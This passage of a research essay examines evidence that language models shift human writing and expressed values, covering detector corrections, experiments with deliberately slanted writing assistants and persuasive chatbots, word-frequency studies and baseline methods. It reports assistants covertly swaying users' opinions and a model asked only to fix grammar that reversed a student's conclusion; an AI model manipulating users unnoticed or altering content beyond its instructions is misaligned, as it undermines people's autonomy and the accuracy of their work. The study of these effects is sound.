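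- 2019: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 per cent
- 2026: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48 per cent

Support seems to have grown by six points, although it has not changed. To correct for this, researchers need people to label a random sample from each period without seeing the dates. They can then estimate the tool's error rates for each period and apply the formula used to correct an AI detector's results. For 2026, this gives (0.48 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 40 per cent.

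Human annotators can also disagree with each other and miss things. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) describes a project on historical texts that struggled because the annotators often disagreed about whether a source was positive or negative. For *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an outside expert reviewed posts in which models had found much more moral content than human annotators, and agreed with the models in most cases. But the team had picked those posts because of the disagreement, so the review does not show how often models find moral content that isn't there.

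Labels from the same period as the text are especially valuable, because a reader in 2026 may find a joke from 2012 crueller than its first readers did. *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language* (2018) mentions a project that estimated how abstract people used to find certain words, then checked those estimates against ratings from the 1960s. Researchers could likewise check estimates for a recent baseline against labels that people gave to posts before November 2022.

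Repeated surveys can help show whether a change in published text reflects a change in what people believe. The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions every few years since 1981. If articles become more favourable to immigration while survey answers stay the same, who writes or how they write has probably changed. But surveys are too infrequent to date a change to the months after ChatGPT's release, and they sample the general public rather than the people who publish.

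### Experiments with slanted writing assistants

The strongest evidence that language models can change the values people express comes from experiments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. As the others typed, they saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

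Independent judges labelled each sentence, and when more than one judge labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84 per cent of the time. Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Opinions in the survey shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction.

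Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was still significant among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The survey came soon after the writing, covered one topic, and had no measure of opinion from before the experiment. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues dealt with two of these problems. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The second covered four topics with 1,097 people, whose opinions the team had measured weeks earlier, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how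 users think about important topics*. Participants ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that this included people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect.

The assistant also had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, so writing with it has an effect beyond that of reading its suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that people judge and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for their own. But reading alone can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its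 position than did those who saw none.

There is less evidence on moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios from 1 to 9 and discuss them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average, based on only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

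Because the first rating determined the direction of the argument, some of this movement could have happened anyway. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. The steady average of about 5.4 in the control scenarios doesn't rule this out, because movements from high and low ratings would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Still, the study is small, and its chatbot was instructed to persuade.

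All the assistants and chatbots in these experiments had a deliberate slant, except those in Röttger's study. The experiments show that a slanted model can change people's opinions, but they do not measure how much the models people ordinarily use have done so.

### What editing does to an essay's position

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested models with no deliberate slant. Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among the 27 who had the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than in the control group. This increase is relative, so a share of 20 per cent, for example, would become about 34 per cent.

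The researchers randomly assigned access to the model but not heavy use of it. People with no firm view may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people given access with the control group would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect.

In Röttger's study, by contrast, AI made writers seem more extreme. The tasks may explain the difference. The models in that study always received the writer's own position, as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph, and presented it more forcefully. Someone who asks for an essay about money and happiness without taking a side is likely to get a balanced one. If so, models push some texts towards neutrality and others towards extremes, and an average over many texts could hide both effects.

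Abdulhai's team also used a small human baseline from 2021, when 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. The students' own revisions show how the drafts would have changed without a model, a comparison that is rare in this field.

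The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent, whereas the students changed most parts of speech by less than 5 per cent. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason.

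The paper describes such changes of conclusion as frequent, but it gives examples rather than a count. The embeddings cannot provide a count, because a sentence and its opposite contain nearly the same words and can have similar embeddings. To find out how often a light edit changes a conclusion, people would have to label the position of each essay before and after editing without knowing which version they were reading.

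The team's analysis of peer reviews shows a change in standards of judgement outside the laboratory. They took about 9,000 submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, each with one review that a detector classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to list poor clarity as a weakness, while the AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on reproducibility. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain these results. But reviewers who rely on a model may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how much time they spend on a review.

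### Is cheerfulness a value?

On the open web, the clearest change is in tone. In 33 monthly samples of new websites, Dolezal and colleagues found that the share of pages with positive sentiment rose with the AI share. The correlation was 0.56, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.27 to 0.76. Sites that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites.

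If other sites kept their score and AI sites made up 35 per cent of the total, the overall average would rise from 0.34 to about 0.47 (0.65 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.70). This could happen without any author becoming more cheerful. The AI sites may also include more advertising, which was already cheerful before ChatGPT. The sentiment tool adds uncertainty because its developers trained it on tweets. Dolezal's team also gave it only the first 500 characters of each page's text, and many pages begin with a friendly welcome, with any complaints coming later.

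The experiments partly support the result. Röttger's readers found more hope and less anger in the AI versions. But in the self-driving car essays, the models increased positive words by 37 to 54 per cent and negative words by 24 to 38 per cent, making the language more emotional overall, not just more cheerful.

A more cheerful tone counts as value drift in the broad sense, which includes emotional positions, but it is weak evidence of moral or political change. A cheerful sentence can announce a harsh policy, as in "We're delighted to announce longer prison sentences", and a warm description of a sofa takes no moral position. The change in tone would be more significant if texts on the same subject had also become less critical. Researchers could check, for example, whether a smaller share of reviews advise against a hotel, or whether fewer articles about a new mine mention its opponents.

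### The direction in which models lean

Differences between models' moral judgements and people's suggest which changes to look for. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models' ratings of 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour with existing ratings from a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more severe than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less severe. The gap was widest for loyalty. Among most companies' models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human average.

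Loyalty is therefore a better test of model influence than care. Words about both were becoming more common in the late twentieth century, so a further rise in care words would be weak evidence of model influence, while a fall in loyalty words after 2022 would reverse the earlier trend. The prediction of a fall is tentative because Kirgis had only one human sample and few questions per category, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not resemble what it writes when someone asks for help with a speech.

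Comparing a source with a model's summary of it is a more direct way to measure drift. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophy from several cultures. It recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. It preserved the values in United Nations documents better. GPT-3 at that time had little of the later training that shapes chatbots, so these cases are better evidence about the text it learned from than about current products.

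### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the feedback loop between people and models could make a set of beliefs or values dominant and very hard to dislodge. Their mathematical version concerns a group that is trying to estimate an unknown quantity:

1. Each person makes a noisy observation of the quantity at every step and keeps a running estimate.
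2. The model combines everyone's estimates, giving each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁.
3. Each person combines their own observations with the model's estimate, giving its confidence a weight of λ₂.
4. The process repeats, and everyone treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own.

With N − 1 people and one model, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, new observations eventually correct early mistakes and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people and both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, set to 0.2, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.

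Even a billion users might not cross this threshold, because the weight the model gives each person would probably shrink as the number of people grew. If the model averaged 100 people, each would have a weight of 0.01. If they trusted it half as much as themselves, the figure would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, and there would be no lock-in. The equations also leave out conversation between people and any source of information for the model besides its users. They assume there is a truth to find, which is disputed for values.

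Laboratory work supports one step in the feedback loop between people and AI, in which AI output influences human judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

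Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and the models behind ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main diversity score is high when two randomly chosen concepts usually belong to distant branches. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model.

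The researchers reason that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. That is a fair argument, but it does not show that the new version had absorbed users' beliefs and fed them back. A version that was better at some task would attract more requests for that task, which would also reduce the diversity of messages. People may also have moved between the two models as the models' abilities changed. In a further analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

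The messages also show what people asked about, not what they believed. Ten people could ask about abortion and hold ten different views. Lock-in means that a belief persists against contrary evidence, and a year of falling diversity cannot show that this has happened. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. A long series of dated texts, labelled by the position each one takes, would be a better test because it could show whether minority positions disappear and fail to return.

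### Whether the past should be the standard

Many people would object that older text has no moral authority. American writing from 1910 associated women with words like "placid" and "delicate", and the weakening of such stereotypes is progress by most people's standards. Treating every departure from a baseline as damage would mean regretting that progress. Some changes since 2022 could also be improvements, for example if models have made online arguments less cruel than they were in 2019. Kirgis similarly questions whether developers should want a model's moral judgements to match the average person's.

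The objection rules out using a baseline as a target, but not using it to measure change. If support for a position falls from 40 to 30 per cent of articles, people still have to argue about its merits, but without the measurement they might not know there was a change to discuss.

How a change came about also matters. A person who abandons a prejudice after hearing a good argument can explain why and reconsider. Most of the people in Jakesch's experiment did not notice their assistant was taking sides, so they had little chance to weigh its influence. Someone could welcome the opinion they ended up with and still object to being influenced without noticing.

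Writers' own wishes are another standard that does not depend on the past. Röttger's team asked writers how acceptable they would find different effects of AI on their text, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated making their writing clearer at 80.8 and making their political views seem more extreme at 35.0. By that standard, some of the drift is unwelcome to the people producing it. But when the team warned another group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, those writers chose the AI version about as often as before.

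## Separating the models' influence from ordinary change

Several other things changed around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any of them could produce a break in a series after 2022.

| Rival cause | How it can look like model influence | A partial check |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Articles about AI use "align" and "prompt" more often | Compare texts on the same subject |
| New authors | The CHI conference nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2026 | Follow the same people over time |
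| Platform rules | arXiv now limits each submitter to two new papers a month | Look for the change on other platforms |
| End of the pandemic | News from 2020 and 2021 is an unusual starting point | Start the baseline several years earlier |
| Earlier trends | Some marker words were already becoming more common | Compare with a projected trend |
| New recording software | "Um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020 | Run one program on all the recordings |

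In the last example, Yakura and colleagues suspected that YouTube had switched to transcription software that writes out hesitations, so they transcribed all their recordings again with a single program.

No single comparison rules out every cause in the table. Researchers have checked when the change happened, whether it appears in unscripted speech, how widely it has spread, and whether it brings language closer to the way models write.

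### Timing: a comparison series built from other words

The comparison series that Yakura and colleagues built for "delve" is called a synthetic control. Economists use the same method to judge, for example, the effect of a new tax in one region by comparing it with a weighted average of other regions. In the speech study, words take the place of regions:

1. Score each word by how strongly ChatGPT favours it.
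2. Take the tenth of words with scores closest to zero, and keep the 100 that are most similar in meaning to "delve". These are the donor words.
3. Find weights for the donors, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, so that their weighted average follows the use of "delve" as closely as possible in the four years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Continue the same weighted average to May 2024 and compare it with the real use of "delve".

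Suppose the method gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three donor words, and a year after the release these words occur in 12, 9 and 6 of every 1,000 talks. The synthetic "delve" is then 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.9 per 1,000. If the real "delve" occurs in 15 of every 1,000, the estimated effect is 5.1 per 1,000.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the team repeated the procedure for every donor word, as if ChatGPT used that word unusually often too. For each word, they divided the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it. The p-value is the share of words with a ratio at least as large as that of "delve". The 0.010 for academic talks is about the lowest value possible with 100 donors (1/101), so "delve" must have had a larger ratio than all of them. The 0.03 for science and technology podcasts means about two donor words had larger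 ratios than "delve".

"Comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also became more common in the talks. The words that rose significantly were mainly ones ChatGPT strongly favours, and none of the words it favours most fell significantly. New topics can't easily explain this pattern, because these words don't belong to any one subject.

A synthetic control removes the effects of causes that change the donor words in the same way, such as a shift in the kind of talk that universities upload. It can't remove the effect of a cause that began in late 2022 and changed only the words ChatGPT uses unusually often. If speakers now say "delve into" instead of a donor word with a similar meaning, the donor word becomes rarer, which exaggerates the gap. Some speakers may also have mentioned "delve" only to joke about it as a sign of AI writing.

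### Unscripted speech: marker words and their synonyms

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology to avoid scripted speech. They excluded 2022 and took equal numbers of each podcast's episodes from before and after that year, 1,326 in all.

They started with 34 marker words that earlier research had found were becoming more common in written English, of which 20 occurred in the podcasts. For comparison, they counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". The marker words became about 23 per cent more common on average (weighted log ratio of 0.210, p < 0.001). The synonyms became about 3 per cent more common, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups is significant (p of about 0.004, calculated from the published results).

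The individual words are less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but the increase was not significant, and the counts were only about 31 before and 50 after. "Realm" and "crucial", which ChatGPT is well known for using often, fell significantly. "Align" rose significantly, perhaps because technology podcasts now often discuss aligning AI with human values.

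Because the words varied so much, a few frequent ones could dominate the test. Repeating it with each word as a single observation prevents this, and gives an average increase of about 25 per cent with a p-value of about 0.02. This is weaker evidence than the published figure, but it still favours a real increase.

The balance between podcasts is a more serious problem. The numbers of episodes were equal, but Lex Fridman's interviews became much longer, so their share of the words rose from 21 per cent in the earlier sample to 31 per cent in the later one. If Fridman's guests have always used more formal vocabulary than other speakers, some of the increase comes from this shift. Comparing the two periods within each podcast and then averaging the results would remove this effect.

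Anderson and colleagues also say they can't rule out natural language change. Many of the marker words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, and comparing two blocks of years can't show whether that growth accelerated.

There is similar evidence from prepared speech. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of models, such as "significant", became more common in both. The papers and talks come from the same research community, so they share most of their subjects and authors, but conference speakers may well be reading from a script.

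### Breadth: the same kinds of words in 34 languages

If the change came from a journal's style guide or a fashion in English slang, it should not appear in other languages. Juzek (2026) looked for it in 7.1 billion tokens of online news in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*.

To find the words that models overuse in each of 34 languages, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, had GPT-4.1 mini complete the first half of each, and compared its endings with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the languages.

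Juzek then measured how use of each language's top 20 overused words changed between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while comparison words that the model and journalists used equally often became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including Romanian (89 per cent), German (71 per cent) and English (26 per cent), and less common in eight, with the largest drops in Persian (33 per cent), Japanese (30 per cent) and Korean (22 per cent).

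All 34 changes were statistically significant, including the eight declines. With samples this large, almost any difference is significant, so the agreement between languages is more informative. In 26 of the 34 languages, the overused words rose more or fell less than the comparison words Juzek matched to them by part of speech. If each language were a coin toss, 26 or more heads would come up about once in 700 tries.

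The languages are not really independent, though, because newspapers around the world translate the same agency reports. The size of the increase also depends on how many words the researcher follows, and falls to 9.9 per cent with the top 50. Google's model, Gemini, overuses a rather different set of words (correlation 0.46), so these results mainly concern the models behind ChatGPT.

The news collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of their source. If a language's sample gained business news and lost local reports, the use of "emphasise" could change without any journalist writing differently. Juzek suspects such shifts explain some of the declines, but they could equally explain some of the increases.

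The years 2020 and 2021 are also a poor baseline because so much of the news was about the pandemic. Juzek partly addresses this problem with figures going back to 2012 for ten languages. The average use of selected words for care, emphasis and importance rose slowly or not at all until 2022, then climbed considerably. The end of the pandemic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because journalists can use chatbots at work, the study can't show whether anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

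### Direction: does text move towards the models?

If models caused a change, later writing should differ from the baseline in the same ways that model writing does. Checking this requires model-written text that matches the baseline in subject and genre.

AI-Brown, a collection made by Milička and colleagues, meets this need for British English. They gave models the first 500 words of each of the 500 texts in BE21, the balanced collection from around 2021, and asked them to continue in the same manner and style. The rest of each text, about 1,500 words, is what the human author wrote next. The phrase "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the models' continuations, compared with 7 in BE21. It is rare in the output of models without the later training that turns them into assistants.

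To test the direction of a change, a researcher measures several features in the baseline, the model text and the later text, giving three lists of numbers: b, m and n. The change in published text is c = n − b, and the direction of the models is d = m − b. The cosine shows how closely the two agree:

cosine = (c · d) / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if later text has moved straight towards the models, 0 if it has moved at right angles to them, and −1 if it has moved directly away. In the example below, each feature is measured in units of its usual year-to-year variation.

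| | Word length | Adjectives | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model text minus baseline (d) | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Later text minus baseline (c) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Change expected from the earlier trend | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change left over | 0 | 1 | −1 |

For the whole change, c · d is 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 20. The lengths of c and d are 3 and 7, so the cosine is 20/21, or 0.95. With three independent features, a random direction would give a cosine at least this high only about 2 per cent of the time.

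Most of that agreement comes from a trend that began before ChatGPT. The cosine for the remaining change is 5 / (1.41 × 7), or 0.51, which a random direction would match or exceed about a quarter of the time. This is very weak evidence of model influence, although the evidence looked strong before the earlier trend was removed.

This problem is likely to be common, because models learn from recent human writing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that models may amplify words that people were already using more. Researchers should therefore also run the test on a period that ended before ChatGPT's release, such as 2015 to 2019. If human writing was already becoming more like the models' output then, the same trend after 2022 is much weaker evidence of their influence.

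Two studies have had a model rewrite human text from before ChatGPT to see whether the rewrites reproduce changes found in later writing. Miletić and Falk found that they did so for word use, and broadly as well for style. They concluded that many of the shifts come from growing use of models. Mak and Walasek examined 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), later reports were more positive and differed in vocabulary and formality, and GPT rewrites of the old reports reproduced several of these changes.

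Rewriting and continuation can give different directions, and rewriting is probably closer to what most writers ask of a model. Directions also differ between models. Milička and colleagues found that each model shifts style in its own way and that there is no single "AI language". In their Czech collection, the most common four-word phrase occurs 346 times per million words, but about four-fifths of the examples came from an experimental version of Gemini that tended to repeat itself. Averaging all the models would make one model's fault look like a feature of AI writing. It is safer to calculate a direction for each model and genre and report them all.

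### Using a model or picking up its habits

In written text, none of these tests can distinguish people using a model from people picking up its habits. A researcher can estimate how far text has moved towards the models by dividing c · d by the squared length of d. For the change left over in the example, this gives 5/49, or about a tenth of the way. The average would be the same whether a model had written one text in ten or every author had moved a tenth of the way.

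The spread of the individual texts can help distinguish the two cases. In one, a tenth of the texts lie far from the rest, while in the other, all of them have moved slightly. Light editing makes these patterns hard to tell apart.

An experiment can separate a model's influence from ordinary change by measuring people's language after the model is taken away. In a newer version of their study, Yakura's team randomly assigned people to talk with an AI partner that used particular words. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, reports that the participants used those words more often after the AI had stopped supplying them. People can therefore pick up habits from a model, but a short experiment doesn't show how long those habits last or how much of the change in public language they explain.

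The effect may be ordinary, since people tend to adopt some of the style of whoever they are talking to. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured this in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted to the model about as much as people adapt to one another. Chatbots are unusual because millions of people are talking to the same few models.

Updates to the models offer another test. When a new version uses a word less often, text that people copy from it should change immediately, while a habit they picked up from earlier versions should take longer to fade. Yakura and colleagues found that editing an abstract with early versions of ChatGPT raised the odds of "delve" appearing in it more than 300-fold. The increase was about 100-fold for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, and about 40-fold for GPT-4o, from May 2024. The fall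 in "delve" during 2024 could thus have come partly from newer models using the word less, as well as from authors avoiding it.

Han points out that the public was learning to associate "delve" with AI at about the same time, so the word's history alone can't settle the question. A better test would compare words that models favour equally but that differ in how well known they are as signs of AI. If only the well-known words decline, people are probably avoiding them.

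### How a frozen baseline ages

Each year, a frozen baseline becomes a worse guide to how people would be writing without models, because the trend projected from it becomes less certain.

Suppose a researcher has a word's yearly frequency from 2013 to 2022. If the figures scatter around a straight line and each departure is temporary, the standard error of a forecast for year x is:

error = s √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

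Here s is the typical departure from the line, n is the number of years in the baseline (10), the xᵢ are those years, and x̄ is their average (2017.5).

Language often changes more permanently, because a new expression that catches on one year is usually still there the next. If each year's departure from the usual change is permanent, the errors accumulate:

error = s √(h + h²/k)

In this formula, s is the typical variation in the yearly change, h is the number of years after 2022, and k is the number of yearly changes in the baseline (9). With s set at 0.4 uses per million words in both cases, the 95 per cent margins are:

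| Forecast for | Departures are temporary | Departures accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ±1.1 | ±1.0 |
| 2026 | ±1.3 | ±2.2 |
| 2030 | ±1.6 | ±3.6 |
| 2036 | ±2.1 | ±5.5 |

Suppose models have added a constant 2 uses per million. If departures accumulate, this effect is larger than the ±1.8 margin in 2025 but not the wider margin in 2026. An eightfold increase in a word's use will remain easy to detect for many years, but a modest change in an ordinary word may already be too small to separate from normal change.

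Collecting more old text won't remove most of this uncertainty, which is about how people would have written without the models. Even the wider margins assume that language would have kept changing in the same way, and another pandemic or a new social network could break that pattern. A researcher with a longer series can at least find out how large such errors usually are by pretending that the baseline ended in 2015, forecasting the frequencies of many words in 2019, and comparing the forecasts with the actual frequencies.

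### New text that people demonstrably wrote

Fresh human text would reduce the need for forecasts. The simplest way to get it is to have people write under supervision without a model, as in an exam.

Researchers can also use supervised writing to separate direct use of models from habits that writers have picked up. Suppose "delve" occurs 3 times per million words in both exam essays and ordinary essays from 2019. In 2026, it occurs 6 times per million in exam essays and 24 times in ordinary ones. Exam writers have no model at hand, so the increase of 3 per million in their essays must come from picked-up habits or ordinary language change. The increase in ordinary essays is 21 per million, and the other 18 probably come from writers using models directly. The researcher needs old exams as well as new ones, because people write differently by hand and under time pressure.

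Supervision is impractical for a novel or a newspaper. In *Old Books and Verified Text* (2026), the programmer Evan Czaplicki proposes applying the principle of the exam room to essays and books. An editing program would record every keystroke and its time, and the computer would use a built-in secret key to sign each entry along with codes for the device and the author. The program might have to disable copying and pasting from other programs. The signed record would stay with the text as it passed from the author to the publisher and on to readers centuries later.

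Czaplicki expects some people to forge such records, and suggests making "Verified Text" a legal term, with penalties like those for counterfeiting. He also dislikes the idea of strangers reading his early drafts. A trusted organisation might check the record without publishing it, but he hasn't worked out how.

A writer could cheat more simply by reading a chatbot's answer from a phone and typing it in, which would produce genuine keystrokes. Real drafting usually involves more deletions and rearrangement than copying, but a determined cheat could imitate that too, so the proposal is better at protecting honest authors from suspicion than at catching dishonest ones.

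Authors who volunteer for such a scheme will also be unusual, since many will dislike AI and may deliberately avoid words it overuses. Ordinary writers paid to work under supervision would be a better sample for measuring drift. Their text still wouldn't show how people would write without models, because these writers read the same websites as everyone else.

### People with little exposure to models

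Ordinary change can also be estimated by studying people who rarely use models or read their output. Suppose "delve" rises from 3 to 9 uses per million words among heavy users and from 2 to 3 among people with little exposure. The estimated effect of the models is (9 − 3) − (3 − 2), or 5 uses per million words. No forecast is necessary because both groups lived through the same events.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the models, which is often doubtful. In Yakura's study, "delve" did not rise significantly in podcasts on religion or sport. Anderson and colleagues would expect little change in rural sermons either. But the speech of preachers and sports commentators is poor evidence of how technology podcasters would have spoken without ChatGPT.

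Models can also influence people who never use a chatbot, through friends, colleagues and the news. If the small rise in the less exposed group came about this way, the true effect on the heavy users is 6 per million, and subtracting that rise understates it. Anderson and colleagues think strong evidence would require following the same speakers for years and recording how much each uses models and encounters their output. A study starting now would have missed the first four years.

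### Models trained only on old text

A period-limited model can measure how unusual a new text would have seemed at the model's cutoff date. Luo and colleagues built one, TypewriterLM, from their collection of English up to 1913. They measure surprise in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

P(text) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. An English letter is normally one byte, so a five-letter word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits to encode, or 2 bits per byte. If the word's probability were one half, it would take only 1 bit, or 0.2 bits per byte.

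The team scored descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. For TypewriterLM and other period-limited models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff date and stayed higher afterwards, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed almost flat. Kocur found a similar effect in Polish by placing old and new words in matched sentences. For the largest model trained on text up to 1918, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for later vocabulary than for vocabulary of the period, a gap absent in modern models.

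These models respond to style as well as to events. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday activities in the style of 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-2 XL, which was trained on modern web pages, fell from 48.2 to 41.2 per cent.

TypewriterLM's training text is far too old to serve as a baseline for measuring ChatGPT's influence, since more than a century of ordinary change would hide any effect. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, is also too old. ChronoGPT is much better suited because it has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers made it to test financial forecasts without using information from after the forecast date.

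With yearly versions, a researcher can compare gaps of equal length. Suppose the 2017 version scores 0.95 bits per byte on new articles from 2017 and 0.99 on articles from 2021, an increase of 0.04. The 2021 version scores 0.94 on articles from 2021 and 1.02 on articles from 2025, an increase of 0.08. The later period then added twice as much surprise. The pandemic falls in the earlier period, so the researcher would need several such comparisons to learn how much the increase normally varies.

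The surprise score can't separate the effect of new topics from that of chatbot prose. An article about a 2025 election contains unfamiliar names, which raise the score, while chatbot prose tends to be predictable, which lowers it. The two effects could cancel out. Doshi and Li partly avoided this by subtracting a newer model's score from an older one's, though new topics still affect the difference. Kocur's matched sentences are more precise. A researcher could use "delve into" and "explore" in two otherwise identical sentences and record which one each yearly version of the model assigns the higher probability. The results would show how usage was changing before ChatGPT, but not what caused any change after it.

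Later text that gets past a date filter can also teach the model attitudes and phrasing, which are much harder to notice than the leaked facts that Luo's team traced. Chat training can introduce modern language too, so scoring should use the raw model, before it is trained to answer questions.
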